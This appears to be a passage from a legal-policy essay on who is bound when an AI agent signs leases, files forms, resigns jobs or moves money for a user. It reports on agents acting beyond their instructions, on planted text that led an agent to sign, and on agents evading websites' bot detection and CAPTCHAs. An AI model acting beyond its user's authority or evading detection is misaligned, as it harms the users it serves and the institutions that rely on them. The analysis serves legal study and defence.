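When someone shops online without an agent, she usually authorizes the purchase, makes it and accepts the terms all at once, because she sees the terms and clicks, and the seller takes the click as agreement. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, a commentary from a US law firm, explains that agents spread these steps over settings, instructions and clicks that may be weeks apart. A standing instruction may show that the user permitted a category of purchase, and an automated click may show that a purchase went through, but neither necessarily shows that she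 accepted the terms.

### Names that a machine added

Courts have faced a simpler version of this problem, in which a machine put someone's name on a document. In *Parma Tile Mosaic & Marble Co. v. Short* (1996), the New York Court of Appeals considered a name printed in a fax header. A tile company was reluctant to supply a large quantity of ceramic tile to a subcontractor unless someone guaranteed payment. The general contractor, MRLS, faxed two pages that the tile company took to be a guarantee. Nobody had signed them, but MRLS had programmed its fax machine to print "MRLS Construction" at the top of every page it sent. The tile company delivered the goods. The subcontractor's owner later died with bills unpaid, and MRLS refused to pay them.

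The trial court held that the header was a signature, and a first appeal court agreed. The Court of Appeals reversed because the machine printed the same header on everything, so programming it did not show that MRLS intended to authenticate these two pages. "The intent to authenticate the particular writing at issue must be demonstrated," the court wrote. This is the clearest support for looking at the single act. But the court also quoted an older opinion under which the intent may be "actual or apparent", and it considered what the header would have conveyed to the tile company before ruling against the company on that ground too.

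The English High Court reached a similar result in *J Pereira Fernandes v Mehta* (2006). A Portuguese bed maker was asking a court to wind up a British retailer over unpaid debts. It then received an email offering a personal guarantee of £25,000 from the retailer's director, Nilesh Mehta, in return for a seven-day adjournment. According to CMS's *Sign the bottom*, Mehta had asked an employee to send the email. The email showed an email address at the top but no name at the bottom.

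The bed maker won £24,985.53 in the lower court and lost it on appeal. Out-Law's *Court rules that an email address is not a signature* reports that the judge, Pelling, compared the email address to the fax number that a machine prints on a page. It was incidental and had not been included to give the guarantee authority. A typed name, initials or a pseudonym would have been enough if the sender had meant it as a signature. Pelling added that a party's agent could sign an email by typing the party's name, so Mehta's employee could have signed for him.

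In *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), the County Court at Manchester held that a name added automatically to an email counted as a signature. Neighbours were disputing a right of way to a small plot of land. Shortly before the hearing, their solicitors agreed that one side would buy the plot for £175,000. The seller's solicitor, David Tear, emailed the terms and typed "Many thanks", and his email program added his name, job title and firm. The other solicitor replied to confirm, and the tribunal cancelled the hearing. English law requires a signature on a contract to sell land, and the seller later argued that there was no binding contract because Tear hadn't typed his name.

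The judge ordered the sale to go ahead. Someone had consciously set up the footer, Tear knew it would appear, and his typing "Many thanks" suggested he was relying on it to finish the email. The recipient also had no way to tell an automatic footer from a typed name. If validity depended on that difference, people would need outside evidence to find out whether an email was signed, which the law on land contracts is meant to avoid. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

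The leasing company can cite *Neocleous* to show that a rule someone sets up in advance can supply a signature. But Tear's rule only added his name to emails he had decided to send, and he wrote the settlement terms himself, with his client's authority. MRLS likewise chose to send its fax, and Mehta told an employee to write to the bed maker. Ana's agent, by contrast, may have chosen the lease as well as signed it.

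On another point, her case is weaker than MRLS's or Mehta's. The judges there doubted that the header or the address was meant as a signature at all, but a click on a button marked "sign" plainly is. In her case, the doubt is about whose decision the click expresses. Even a scanned handwritten signature no longer shows whose decision it was. The seller in *Neocleous* accepted that a scan could count because someone has to decide to put it in a particular document, but an agent can now paste it in.

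### What Ana would owe on the lease

If Ana had told her agent to sign this lease, she would owe the $3,600 wherever a court looked for her intent. Suppose instead she had asked it to rent a suitable machine for up to $300 a month, and it chose this one. A court that looked only at the single act would find that she had no intention about this lease, and she would owe nothing. That result seems wrong, because she asked for a lease and got one within her limit. It also fits poorly with UETA's rule that programs can form a contract no person has seen.

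Her earlier decision is a better guide here, provided the court doesn't read it too broadly. If she connected the agent to sort her email, she didn't decide to let it rent equipment. Suppose she did let it rent a machine for 12 months, but the form renews the lease for a second year unless the customer cancels. Her permission covers the first $3,600 but not the second year's $3,600, so the renewal term would need some other basis. Patel raises a similar case, in which a household agent buys a replacement product and the seller's terms turn the purchase into a subscription.

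Patel also thinks users may have a better chance than usual of challenging unfair standard terms. Courts generally reject such challenges because the customer could have read the terms, but that reason is weaker when only her agent opened the page. Patel still expects courts to be reluctant to strike out standard terms. Ana might avoid a harsh cancellation fee with this argument, but she would probably still owe the rent.

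The company would prefer a court to look at what the company could reasonably infer. Troutman (2021), a US law firm, explains that courts typically treat an electronic signature like ink unless there are signs of fraud or that someone else signed. The company emailed Ana a form and received it back complete. But it would have received the same form if a thief had signed it, so the form alone can't be enough. Under the test that Pelling adopted from the Law Commission, which advises on English law, a court considers what the would-be signer's conduct indicates to a reasonable person, so the company has to point to something Ana did.

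| What Ana had told the agent | Intent in the single act | Intent in her earlier decision | What the company could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign this lease | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Rent a suitable machine for up to $300 a month | $0 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Collect quotes and sign nothing | $0 | $0 | $3,600 if her own conduct had suggested that she would sign, otherwise probably $0 |
| Nothing about leases, and a stranger's planted text made it sign | $0 | $0 | Probably $0, unless her conduct had misled the company |

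These figures leave out what she might owe for carelessness or for later using the machine. They also assume the company can't rent the machine to someone else. If it could, its claim would be smaller.

Ana can still argue that she never signed the lease, despite a California law that limits the defences available to people who use AI. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that they can't defend themselves by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would matter if the company sued Ana for the cost of delivering an unwanted machine, but by denying that she signed, she is disputing that a contract exists.

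### Logs, settings and past practice

The leasing company's first evidence would be the signing service's record. *Accountability by Design in Agentic Contract Management* (Priore, 2026), a sponsored article by a Docusign lawyer, describes the certificate that Docusign attaches to a signed agreement. The certificate records who acted, when and in what order, and a seal reveals later changes. Priore concedes that such records fit agents poorly, because an agent works in a continuous stream of steps and nothing in the stream distinguishes filling in a field from accepting a cap on liability.

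The certificate would show that somebody using Ana's email address completed the form at, say, 2:14 a.m. A court needs the agent's log to decide which row of the table applies. Patel recommends a log that separates the user's instructions from the software's inferences, and the terms the merchant showed from those the agent accepted. A log that recorded only "lease completed" would help neither side. A good log might show that Ana wrote "get me some prices for a machine", that the agent took this as a request to rent one, that the company offered a 12-month term, and that the agent accepted it. Ana would have strong evidence that she never decided to sign.

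Ana's permission settings could show whether the agent needed her approval to sign. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, expect a court deciding whether an agent's maker was legally acting for a customer to examine how the customer deployed and configured the agent. The same evidence bears on Ana's intent. If she chose "sign documents without asking", she made a decision about signatures. It is much less clear that she had leases in mind if she accepted a default that allowed "all actions". The date of a setting also matters, because a change she made after the agent signed the lease doesn't show what she had allowed that night.

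Past practice can support the company. Suppose the agent had already signed three one-month rentals from the company at $40 each, and Ana had paid every bill. Her payments would suggest that she had decided to let the agent rent things, and would give the company a reason to trust the next signature. They would be stronger support for a fourth month at $40 than for a year at $300.

The signing service's own terms give the leasing company limited help. In a business agreement from May, Docusign (2026) defines an authorised user as "one individual natural person" with a unique email address and a user identity that nobody else may share, so an agent can't itself be a user. If it works through a person's login, the record names the person. Separate business terms from Docusign (2025) make customers responsible for all use of their accounts, but the customer here is the leasing company, which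 sent the form. Ana is the signer, whom Docusign defines as "a person" that a user designates to act on a document. In any case, terms between Docusign and one party don't decide whether the lease binds the other, just as eBay's terms didn't bind the German account holder to the bidder.

Some official products do not offer signing. Anthropic's *Docusign*, the page for a connector that links Claude to the service, lists 24 tools for tasks such as creating a set of documents, changing its recipients and sending reminders. None of their names suggests signing. However, an agent in Ana's browser can still open the emailed link and click to sign.

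People in the signature industry have proposed different limits on what agents should do. *Agreements in the Era of Agentic AI* (Shaughnessy, 2026), by Docusign's chief legal officer, argues that people should still make the final commitment when the value or risk is high. It proposes that agents' preparatory work carry an "agentic certificate" recording their limits, the data they relied on and what they did. Viky Manaila, president of the Cloud Signature Consortium, a standards group, expects agents to sign low-risk documents such as terms and conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Cloud Signature Consortium sees decade of work reflected in EUDI Wallet rollout*. The two views are compatible, but a $3,600 lease falls between low and high risk, and even terms and conditions can include a subscription.

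### Sole control under EU rules

EU law deals more directly with who was able to make a signature. Its eIDAS Regulation recognises a basic electronic signature, which is any electronic data that the signer uses to sign, and two stronger kinds. Adobe's *Electronic Signature Laws & Regulations* gives four requirements for an advanced signature:

1. It is uniquely linked to the signer.
2. It can identify the signer.
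3. The signer makes it with data, such as a secret key, that she can "with a high level of confidence, use under his sole control".
4. It is linked to the document so that anyone can detect a later change.

A qualified signature is an advanced signature that also uses a special certificate and a secure device. Throughout the EU, it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

Suppose Ana lived in Spain and a provider kept her signing key on its server. She would unlock the key with a PIN and a code that the provider texted her. If she gave the agent her PIN and let it read her texts, it could sign while she slept. She could then argue that she no longer had sole control of the key, so the signature on the lease wasn't an advanced electronic signature.

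The leasing company could answer that the requirement concerns what the signer "can" do, and the service lets her keep the key to herself even if she chose to share her PIN. This reading protects recipients, who can't know what she shared. The company might add that the agent is her tool, so she controls whatever it controls. That is convincing if she directed the signature, but not if the agent could sign without her. Recipients trust advanced signatures because nobody but the signer should have been able to make them, so the better view is probably that an account open to such an agent fails the test. If each signature also needed her fingerprint on a phone that the agent couldn't use, she would keep sole control even if the agent had prepared the whole document.

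She may still be bound by the lease if the signature fails the test. She may still have made a basic signature, and a court can't reject that as evidence just because it isn't qualified. The regulation also leaves the formation of contracts to national law. The company would mainly lose a strong piece of evidence. The consequences are worse where national law requires a qualified signature, as German law does when an electronic document replaces one that must be in writing. A signature that isn't advanced can't be qualified, so in those cases the contract may be void.

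Companies can also apply an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from them and has no equivalent for individuals like Ana. The regulation requires the company to control an advanced seal, but doesn't require sole control, so a business could have software seal its invoices.

### Statements that the signer must vouch for

A person who signs a lease is making a promise, which people have long let others do for them, but a person who signs a sworn statement is vouching that certain facts are true. The withdrawal that Ana's agent filed may not have required a sworn statement, but many benefits and tax forms do.

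Suppose the benefits agency asks Ana to certify, under penalty of perjury, that she earned nothing in November. Her agent ticks the box and signs, although she earned $200 that month. When she set up the agent in October, she could have permitted it to rent a machine in November, but she couldn't yet know what she would earn. Her decision in October therefore can't supply the knowledge that the form requires. The agency could reasonably infer that she had checked the figure, which might justify recovering any overpayment, but the agency's belief doesn't show that she vouched for it.

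Under federal law (28 U.S.C. § 1746), a written declaration can replace an oath if the person making it signs it as true under penalty of perjury. The perjury statute punishes someone who wilfully signs a statement that she "does not believe to be true". If Ana never saw the form, she held no belief about it and probably committed no perjury, but the agency may also have no valid declaration. Her legal position would be much worse if she had told the agent to tick "no earnings" every month, knowing that she sometimes worked.

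A narrower instruction is easier to defend. If Ana writes "I earned nothing in November, send the form", the facts come from her and the agent only passes them on. But she still hasn't seen the exact declaration, which might also cover gifts, savings or a partner's income.

The US Internal Revenue Service separates vouching for a document from adding the signature. It lets a representative sign an individual's tax return only in limited cases, such as illness or a long absence abroad. But when a tax preparer files electronically, the taxpayer can sign Form 8879 to declare under penalty of perjury that she has examined the return and believes it to be true. She can also use the form to authorise the preparer to enter a PIN as her signature. The preparer enters the PIN only after the taxpayer has vouched for that particular return. An agent could take the preparer's place without weakening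 this procedure, as long as it couldn't also sign Form 8879.

Some documents need a notary, an official who witnesses the signing. Under the terms of Docusign's remote notary service, the notary must be a human and meets the signer over a recorded live audio and video link. Ana's agent could prepare the document and book the session, but Ana would have to appear herself. For ordinary forms, Docusign leaves customers to find out whether an agency has its own rules on electronic signatures, so a form can be signed through Docusign and still not meet the agency's requirements.

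## Whether institutions can tell agents from people

A notary on a video call would notice that Ana wasn't there, but her employer, bank, leasing company and benefits agency didn't notice that they were dealing with her agent. Much of the argument about who should bear the loss rests on the assumption that they couldn't have noticed, which is more plausible for some of them than for others. The bank could observe her agent working in a web page for several minutes, whereas the employer received only a finished email.

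### What US banks reported in October 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents inside customer accounts. Customers had usually supplied the login, although most banks require them to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

Mills relies on unnamed sources and lists Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but doesn't say which had found agents. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", a denial that may not cover agents that customers let in.

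Many banks couldn't tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. One executive said it was difficult to tell agents apart, and to tell an authorised agent from one that had gone rogue. In June, two industry leaders had warned that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

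*Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) quotes Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, as saying that the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. Wurster concluded that few clients want to hand their finances to agents. But Schwab can only count the agents it recognises, so the figures leave out any that got in unnoticed.

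Cohen and Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describe most of the restrictions that followed.

| Institution | What it restricted | Exceptions or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents acting for retail customers | The block lasts until the bank's own protective tools are ready |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits | The limit lasts until the bank settles who is liable for payments that AI authorises |
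| Citi | Outside agents logging in or making transactions | Certain data-sharing providers keep read-only access |
| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents on its platforms | None reported |
| Schwab | Unauthorised agents logging in as clients | Approved connections can read data, and some clients trade through them, but they can't move money |

JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents", possibly thousands of them. Bank of America said that a person should approve money leaving an account, and that customers might be unable to trace funds an agent had moved. But the broker Robinhood announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction.

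The restrictions also protect the banks' income. At the average US checking rate of 0.1%, $20,000 in Ana's account earns $20 a year, and an agent that moved it to an account paying 4% would earn her $800. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Critics can argue that the banks are trying to keep idle deposits as much as to protect customers. Lenders have themselves raised the possible loss of deposits with regulators, who privately welcomed the restrictions.

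The two motives are hard to separate because read-only access serves both. One test is how a bank treats transfers between a customer's own accounts. If Ana personally approved her agent's plan to move $15,000 to savings in her own name at another bank, she would run little risk of paying a stranger. If her bank still refused, it would seem to be trying to keep her deposit. Its claim to be protecting her would be more convincing if it allowed this transfer but held the $4,800 payment to an unknown payee.

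### How a website recognises an agent

A website can look for signs of an agent at several points in a visit:

- **The network address.** An agent on its maker's servers may connect from a data centre. One on Ana's laptop uses her home connection.
- **The start of the encrypted connection.** The browser first lists the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of that list are often typical of a particular program, so they work as a fingerprint.
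- **The browser's settings.** Code in the page can ask for the screen size, fonts, time zone and other details. Unusual combinations suggest automation.
- **Behaviour.** The page can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, and how long they pause.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six agents visit test websites with different defences. OpenClaw and one configuration of Claude's Chrome extension got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, so a solved CAPTCHA no longer shows that a person is present. However, the researchers could distinguish all six agents from people and from one another by combining network and browser fingerprints. A general defence may miss an agent that a researcher who has studied it can recognise.

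Agents running on a user's own computer left fewer signs in their network traffic, because they shared the user's IP address and their connection fingerprints often matched those of ordinary Chrome. The human baseline came from the researchers' own visits to the sites on two laptops, so the study can't show how often the method would mistake an ordinary customer for an agent.

Behaviour is a stronger clue than browser settings. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students who booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a purpose-built site. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students moved theirs continuously and typed more slowly and much less evenly. The researchers trained a classifier to label each session as human or as one of the seven agents. They measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when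 the classifier misses sessions or mislabels them. It scored 0.82 using browser settings alone, 0.999 using behaviour alone, and 1 using both.

The classifier's scores fell on tasks that weren't in its training data, to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone and between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser settings added. Bank customers do many things that no training set includes, so these lower scores are probably the better guide to how it would perform at a bank. With both kinds of data, performance levelled off after about a minute, which is soon enough if the bank can briefly hold a payment.

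Detectors also do badly if their only categories are "human" and "bot". Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* Three of them labelled 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent, but through signs they consider coincidental. When the researchers added a separate category for agents, the detectors found every agent session.

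That perfect result calls for some caution because all the agent sessions came from Claude operating Chrome through one automation tool, and the detectors recognised traces of the tool, not of a model's reasoning. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read pages, and this difference may have made the two easier to tell apart. Students and CAPTCHA solvers are also a poor sample of a bank's customers, some of whom dictate their text or navigate without a mouse.

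Even a good detector would produce many false alarms at a bank, because most logins come from people. Suppose agents make 1,000 of a bank's million daily logins. A detector that catches 95% of agent logins and wrongly flags 1% of human logins would flag 950 agent logins and 9,990 human ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. If the bank locked every flagged account, most of the customers it locked out would have logged in themselves.

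### What Proof-of-Agentness proves

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, published in October, start from a different problem. Some websites now welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts, which can flood them with junk at almost no cost. Xu and Li therefore propose asking the visitor for evidence that a language model is taking part. One version is a reading test:

1. The server fills a story template with random names and figures.
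2. It calculates the answer to a question directly from those facts.
3. The visitor receives only the finished story, of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, and the question.
4. The server compares the visitor's answer with its own.

Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, typically within a few seconds. Two simple text-processing scripts managed 21% and 4%.

The test separates models from simple scripts, but it can't show that no human is there. Xu and Li didn't give the questions to people, though anyone who can follow a two-page story should be able to answer them in a few minutes. A model can also take part while a person makes the decisions. Xu and Li count a model as participating if its output helps to interpret information, choose an action or write a response, so Ana's agent would qualify even if she sat at the screen and approved every step. If the agent passed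 the test, her bank would learn that a model was at work, but not whether she had approved the $4,800 payment. A failure wouldn't prove that she was there either, since the models failed 3.5% of the time.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise visitors by their behaviour, using visits to a shopping site by 12 people, several agents and several ordinary bots. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and none classified a person as a program. But the test data included only 24 human visits, made by four people. A detector that wrongly flagged one human visit in ten would have about an 8% chance of making no such mistakes in 24 visits.

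### Programming interfaces, email and uploaded forms

When an agent connects through a programming interface, the institution can't watch how a pointer moves, but it has less need to. If it issued the agent's access token, it knows that software is calling and which company's software it is. Schwab wants approved assistants to connect this way, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to other services. Wurster says this gives the firm "control over that entire experience". Schwab can identify the assistant and stop it from moving money, but it still can't see what the client told it to do.

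Email gives the recipient much less evidence. Ana's employer has only the headers, the time sent and the text, and the headers may look like those of ordinary mail-merge software. A message sent at 2 a.m. proves little, because some people schedule their email and others write it at that hour.

The employer could run the message through an AI-text detector. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. It caught 26% of AI-written text, wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and was especially unreliable below 1,000 characters, which is longer than many resignations. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer tools are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports error rates near zero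 for the best commercial detector, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. Those results predate the current models, and a two-line resignation contains so many stock phrases that a person and a model might write the same one.

A perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't show who decided to send a message. Suppose Ana wrote an angry resignation two years ago and left it in her drafts folder, and her agent sends it while tidying up. The detector would correctly label the letter human-written, even though Ana didn't decide to send it. If she had instead asked a chatbot for a polite letter and sent it herself, her resignation would be valid even though the detector would correctly label the text AI-written.

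Uploaded forms give an institution more evidence than email but less than a web session. The benefits agency can observe the session in which someone uploads the form to its portal, so it can look for the same signs that a bank can. But if Ana's agent filled in the form elsewhere, the agency can't observe the typing. The file may record the date and the program that created it, but people and agents use many of the same programs. The agency would collect more evidence if it had Ana complete the withdrawal on its own web page, though slow or uneven typing wouldn't prove that she understood what she was giving up.

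### Why agents have reason to stay undeclared

Wang and colleagues also tested the free controls that Cloudflare, a website security company, offers against AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked one of the seven agents, Meta's Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

Banks that block every agent they recognise also give makers a reason not to declare their agents. Suppose a bank blocks all declared agents and detects 70% of undeclared ones. A maker that declares its agent loses all its users' business at that bank, while a maker that doesn't keeps 30%. Better detection narrows the gap but can't make declaring the better choice. A total block also means that the agents remaining in customers' accounts are the ones the bank knows least about. Schwab's approved connections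 and Robinhood's open ones, by contrast, give makers a reason to declare.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 in a hacking case over Comet's shopping assistant, *Amazon v. Perplexity*. One of its complaints was that Comet did not disclose when its agent was shopping for a human, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit let a website revoke a third party's access even though users had given that party their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In Amazon's case, the trial court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, and it barred the assistant from the site.

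The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026, holding that the access was the user's own. The court said the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from the user, in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that Amazon was also unlikely to win under California's computer-access law. The court thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

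Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's assistant may therefore shop on Amazon for its users while the case continues in the trial court, to which the Ninth Circuit returned it (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims, so Amazon could still win the case.

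The ruling removes some of the legal pressure on agents like Comet's to identify themselves, but it doesn't require any website to let them in, and banks can still block agents by technical means. Banks may also have a stronger hacking claim against an agent that logs in from its maker's servers with a stored password, because that arrangement is closer to the one in *Power Ventures* than to Comet's. An assistant that works overnight without its user might also fit the court's description less well.

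### What detection does to a claim of reliance

An institution that relies on apparent authority or estoppel has to show that its belief was reasonable, and using a detector limits what it can claim to have believed. Suppose the leasing company hosts the signing page itself, its software marks Ana's session as probably automated at 2:10 a.m., and the agent signs four minutes later. The company would find it hard to argue that it thought Ana was at the keyboard.

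The company could argue instead that it recognised the sender as an agent and believed Ana had authorised it. This fits apparent authority better than her employer's position did. But the company would still have to connect that belief to something Ana had done, such as paying for earlier rentals that the agent signed. For a first lease worth $3,600, the company should probably ask her.

Banks face a similar problem with business accounts. A bank that detects agents using these accounts but ignores the alerts would repeat the mistake of the bank in *Patco*.

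However, detection may help the bank in a dispute with a consumer. Under Regulation E, liability doesn't depend on whether the bank reasonably believed that Ana sent the order. Records showing that the payment came from an assistant to which she had given her password would support the bank's argument that she furnished the access device, while records pointing to a program she had never used would support her argument that she didn't. She could use the records only if the bank had kept them and she could obtain them.

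A bank can't know from an alert alone that an agent is acting, especially if fewer than one in eleven alerts is correct, but it can combine the alert with other facts. In the example with a million logins, the detector flags 10,940 sessions a day. If one in fifty of those also orders a payment to a new payee, the bank has about 219 payments a day to hold or check, which a large bank can manage.

An institution takes a risk if it avoids checking for agents so that it never has an alert to explain. Under UNCITRAL's model law, what a party could reasonably have been expected to know also matters, and US courts compare a bank's security for business accounts with the practice of similar banks. As more banks detect agents, a bank that doesn't will find its ignorance harder to defend. A bank also can't safely assume that whatever gets past its block is human. Citi bars outside agents but also holds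 customers responsible for what those agents do, a term it wouldn't need if the block caught them all.

Nobody would expect a dental practice with five staff to run a detector on its email, but a court could ask why its manager, knowing that agents now write and send email, didn't phone Ana before hiring someone else.

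## What can be undone after an employer, a bank or an agency has acted

Suppose Ana's manager didn't phone. By the time Ana opens her sent folder, her employer has told payroll that she is leaving, her bank has paid $4,800 to a stranger, and the benefits agency has closed her appeal. She has a fair chance of reviving the appeal if she acts within about two months. Getting her job back depends largely on whether her employer agrees, and getting the money back depends largely on whether the stranger does.

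### Taking back a resignation in England

Under English law, a resignation takes effect without the employer's acceptance, and an employee who has given notice can withdraw it only with the employer's consent. In March 1997 an employee named Denham, who was stressed and depressed, handed his supervisor a clear letter of resignation. He changed his mind over the weekend and told the supervisor before the personnel department had read the letter. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that he had resigned.

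In *Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals v Haywood* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a notice of dismissal sent by post took effect only when the employee had read it or had a reasonable chance to. If the same rule applies to resignations, Ana may be able to cancel one emailed at 2 a.m. by reaching her manager before the office opens.

After that, her best hope is the judgment in *Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023). Omar, who had "resigned" before and then reconsidered, spoke words of resignation one morning in February 2020. By his account, he explained at a meeting that afternoon that he had "blown up" under personal pressures, and he and his employer agreed that he would stay. Two days later, he says, the employer told him that his manager couldn't work with him and that the resignation would stand.

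The judge, Stout, reviewed a line of such cases that began in 1977 and drew out the rules that tribunals should apply. Four of them matter most to Ana:

- Words of resignation count only if a reasonable person in the employer's position would think that the employee "really intended" to resign when she used them.
- That person knows everything the employer knew or ought to have known.
- What the employee privately intended is irrelevant, but what she tells the employer soon afterwards is evidence of how things stood.
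- Written notices follow the same rules, although writing usually suggests more thought than a remark made in anger.

Stout called Omar's case finely balanced and sent it back for a full rehearing, because the first tribunal hadn't established what he said or how he had seemed that morning. Hugh Collins described the judgment as "comprehensive and learned" on the UK Labour Law Blog (2024). The tribunal in *Tony Nixon v Burslem Snooker Hall Ltd* treated the judgment as the leading authority on ambiguous resignations.

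The test doesn't suit Ana's case very well. In the cases Stout reviewed, people had chosen their own words and then disputed whether they meant them. They were often angry, unwell or under pressure, and the other side could often see it. Ana's manager can't see any such sign in a polite email from her agent.

She could still point to what the employer knew. If she had agreed on Monday to lead a project in the spring, and the resignation arrived that night without mentioning the project, a reasonable manager might well doubt the resignation. An employer that had itself connected agents to its employees' mailboxes would have even more reason to doubt it.

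A mistake isn't enough by itself to undo a resignation or dismissal. In *Willoughby v CF Capital*, a manager wrongly expected an employee to accept self-employment and sent her a letter ending her job. The company tried to withdraw the letter as a misunderstanding, but the Court of Appeal held the company to it. The company had meant to send that letter, though. The court described the exception, which is open to employees and employers, as a chance to show that "his mind was not in tune with his words". Those words describe Ana quite well if her agent sent something she had asked it only to draft.

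She can also argue that the email wasn't her notice, so she has nothing to withdraw. If a tribunal accepts either argument, the employer that refused to let her return has dismissed her. An employee with enough service can then claim unfair dismissal, though tribunals usually award money and seldom order the employer to take the person back.

### At-will jobs and unemployment benefits

Most US employees work at will, so either side can end the job at any time for almost any reason. Even if Ana proves that the agent resigned on her behalf without her permission, her employer can usually let her go, unless its real reason is unlawful, such as her race or pregnancy. A union agreement or an employment contract may protect her better.

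It still matters who ended the job, because states generally pay unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, but not to those who quit without good cause. If Ana would have received $450 a week for 26 weeks, being treated as having quit without good cause would cost her $11,700.

States differ on what happens when someone gives notice and then tries to withdraw it. In Colorado, the resignation remains voluntary if the employer refuses the withdrawal, even before the last working day, according to a ruling reproduced in Hall Approved's *Cunliffe v. Industrial Claim Appeals Office of the State*. Minnesota has a similar rule by statute (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025).

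In California, more depends on what the employer has done in the meantime. Under *Voluntary Quit VQ 5*, guidance from the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), a resignation still counts as the worker's own act if the employer accepted it and then, before she tried to withdraw it, made a firm offer to a replacement or spent substantially on finding one. The wording suggests that an employer that refuses the withdrawal before doing either may have ended the job itself.

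This is more favorable to workers than some older California decisions. According to vLex's *Rabago v Unemployment Ins*, in the early 1950s the state's appeals board had treated an attempt to withdraw a resignation as a request for re-employment, which the employer could refuse. Even the worker in *Rabago* conceded that he would have been too late if the employer had already hired someone.

The agent's wording could hurt her too. If it politely wrote that she would stay until the employer found a replacement, California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135* would treat the separation as a voluntary quit, even though she might expect hiring the replacement to count as the employer's decision to end her job.

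Federal employees have more protection. Under a regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 5. Administrative Personnel § 5.715.202 Resignation*, an agency that refuses to let an employee withdraw a resignation before it takes effect must have a valid reason and explain it. Hiring a replacement, or committing to hire one, is a valid reason, but avoiding disciplinary proceedings is not. In the case of an employee named Cook, the MSPB, which hears federal employees' appeals, found that the agency had not shown a valid reason.

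The District of Columbia has a similar rule for retirement applications. The D.C. Office of Employee Appeals describes a case in which a fire chief wanted to withdraw an application, but the department had already committed to promoting someone else into the post. An administrative judge accepted that commitment as a valid reason to refuse the withdrawal.

The table assumes that the resignation counts as Ana's and that she tries to withdraw it before her last day.

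| Situation | Before the employer commits to a replacement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a job in England | Only if the employer agrees | Only if the employer agrees |
| Keeping an at-will job in the US | Only if the employer agrees | Only if the employer agrees |
| Keeping a US federal job | The agency needs a valid reason to refuse | The agency has a valid reason |
| Unemployment benefits in California | She may qualify if the employer refuses | She has probably quit |
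| Unemployment benefits in Colorado or Minnesota | She has quit if the employer refuses | She has quit if the employer refuses |

In California, if the employer makes an offer to someone else on Thursday, a call on Wednesday could be worth $11,700 more to her than a call on Friday.

These rules apply only to people who gave notice. Under Minnesota's definition, an employee has quit if the decision to end the job was the employee's "at the time the employment ended". If the agent acted on its own and Ana objected the next morning, the decision was never hers. She would have to persuade the state's benefits office of that, probably by showing it the agent's log and proof that she called.

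### Money that arrives within seconds

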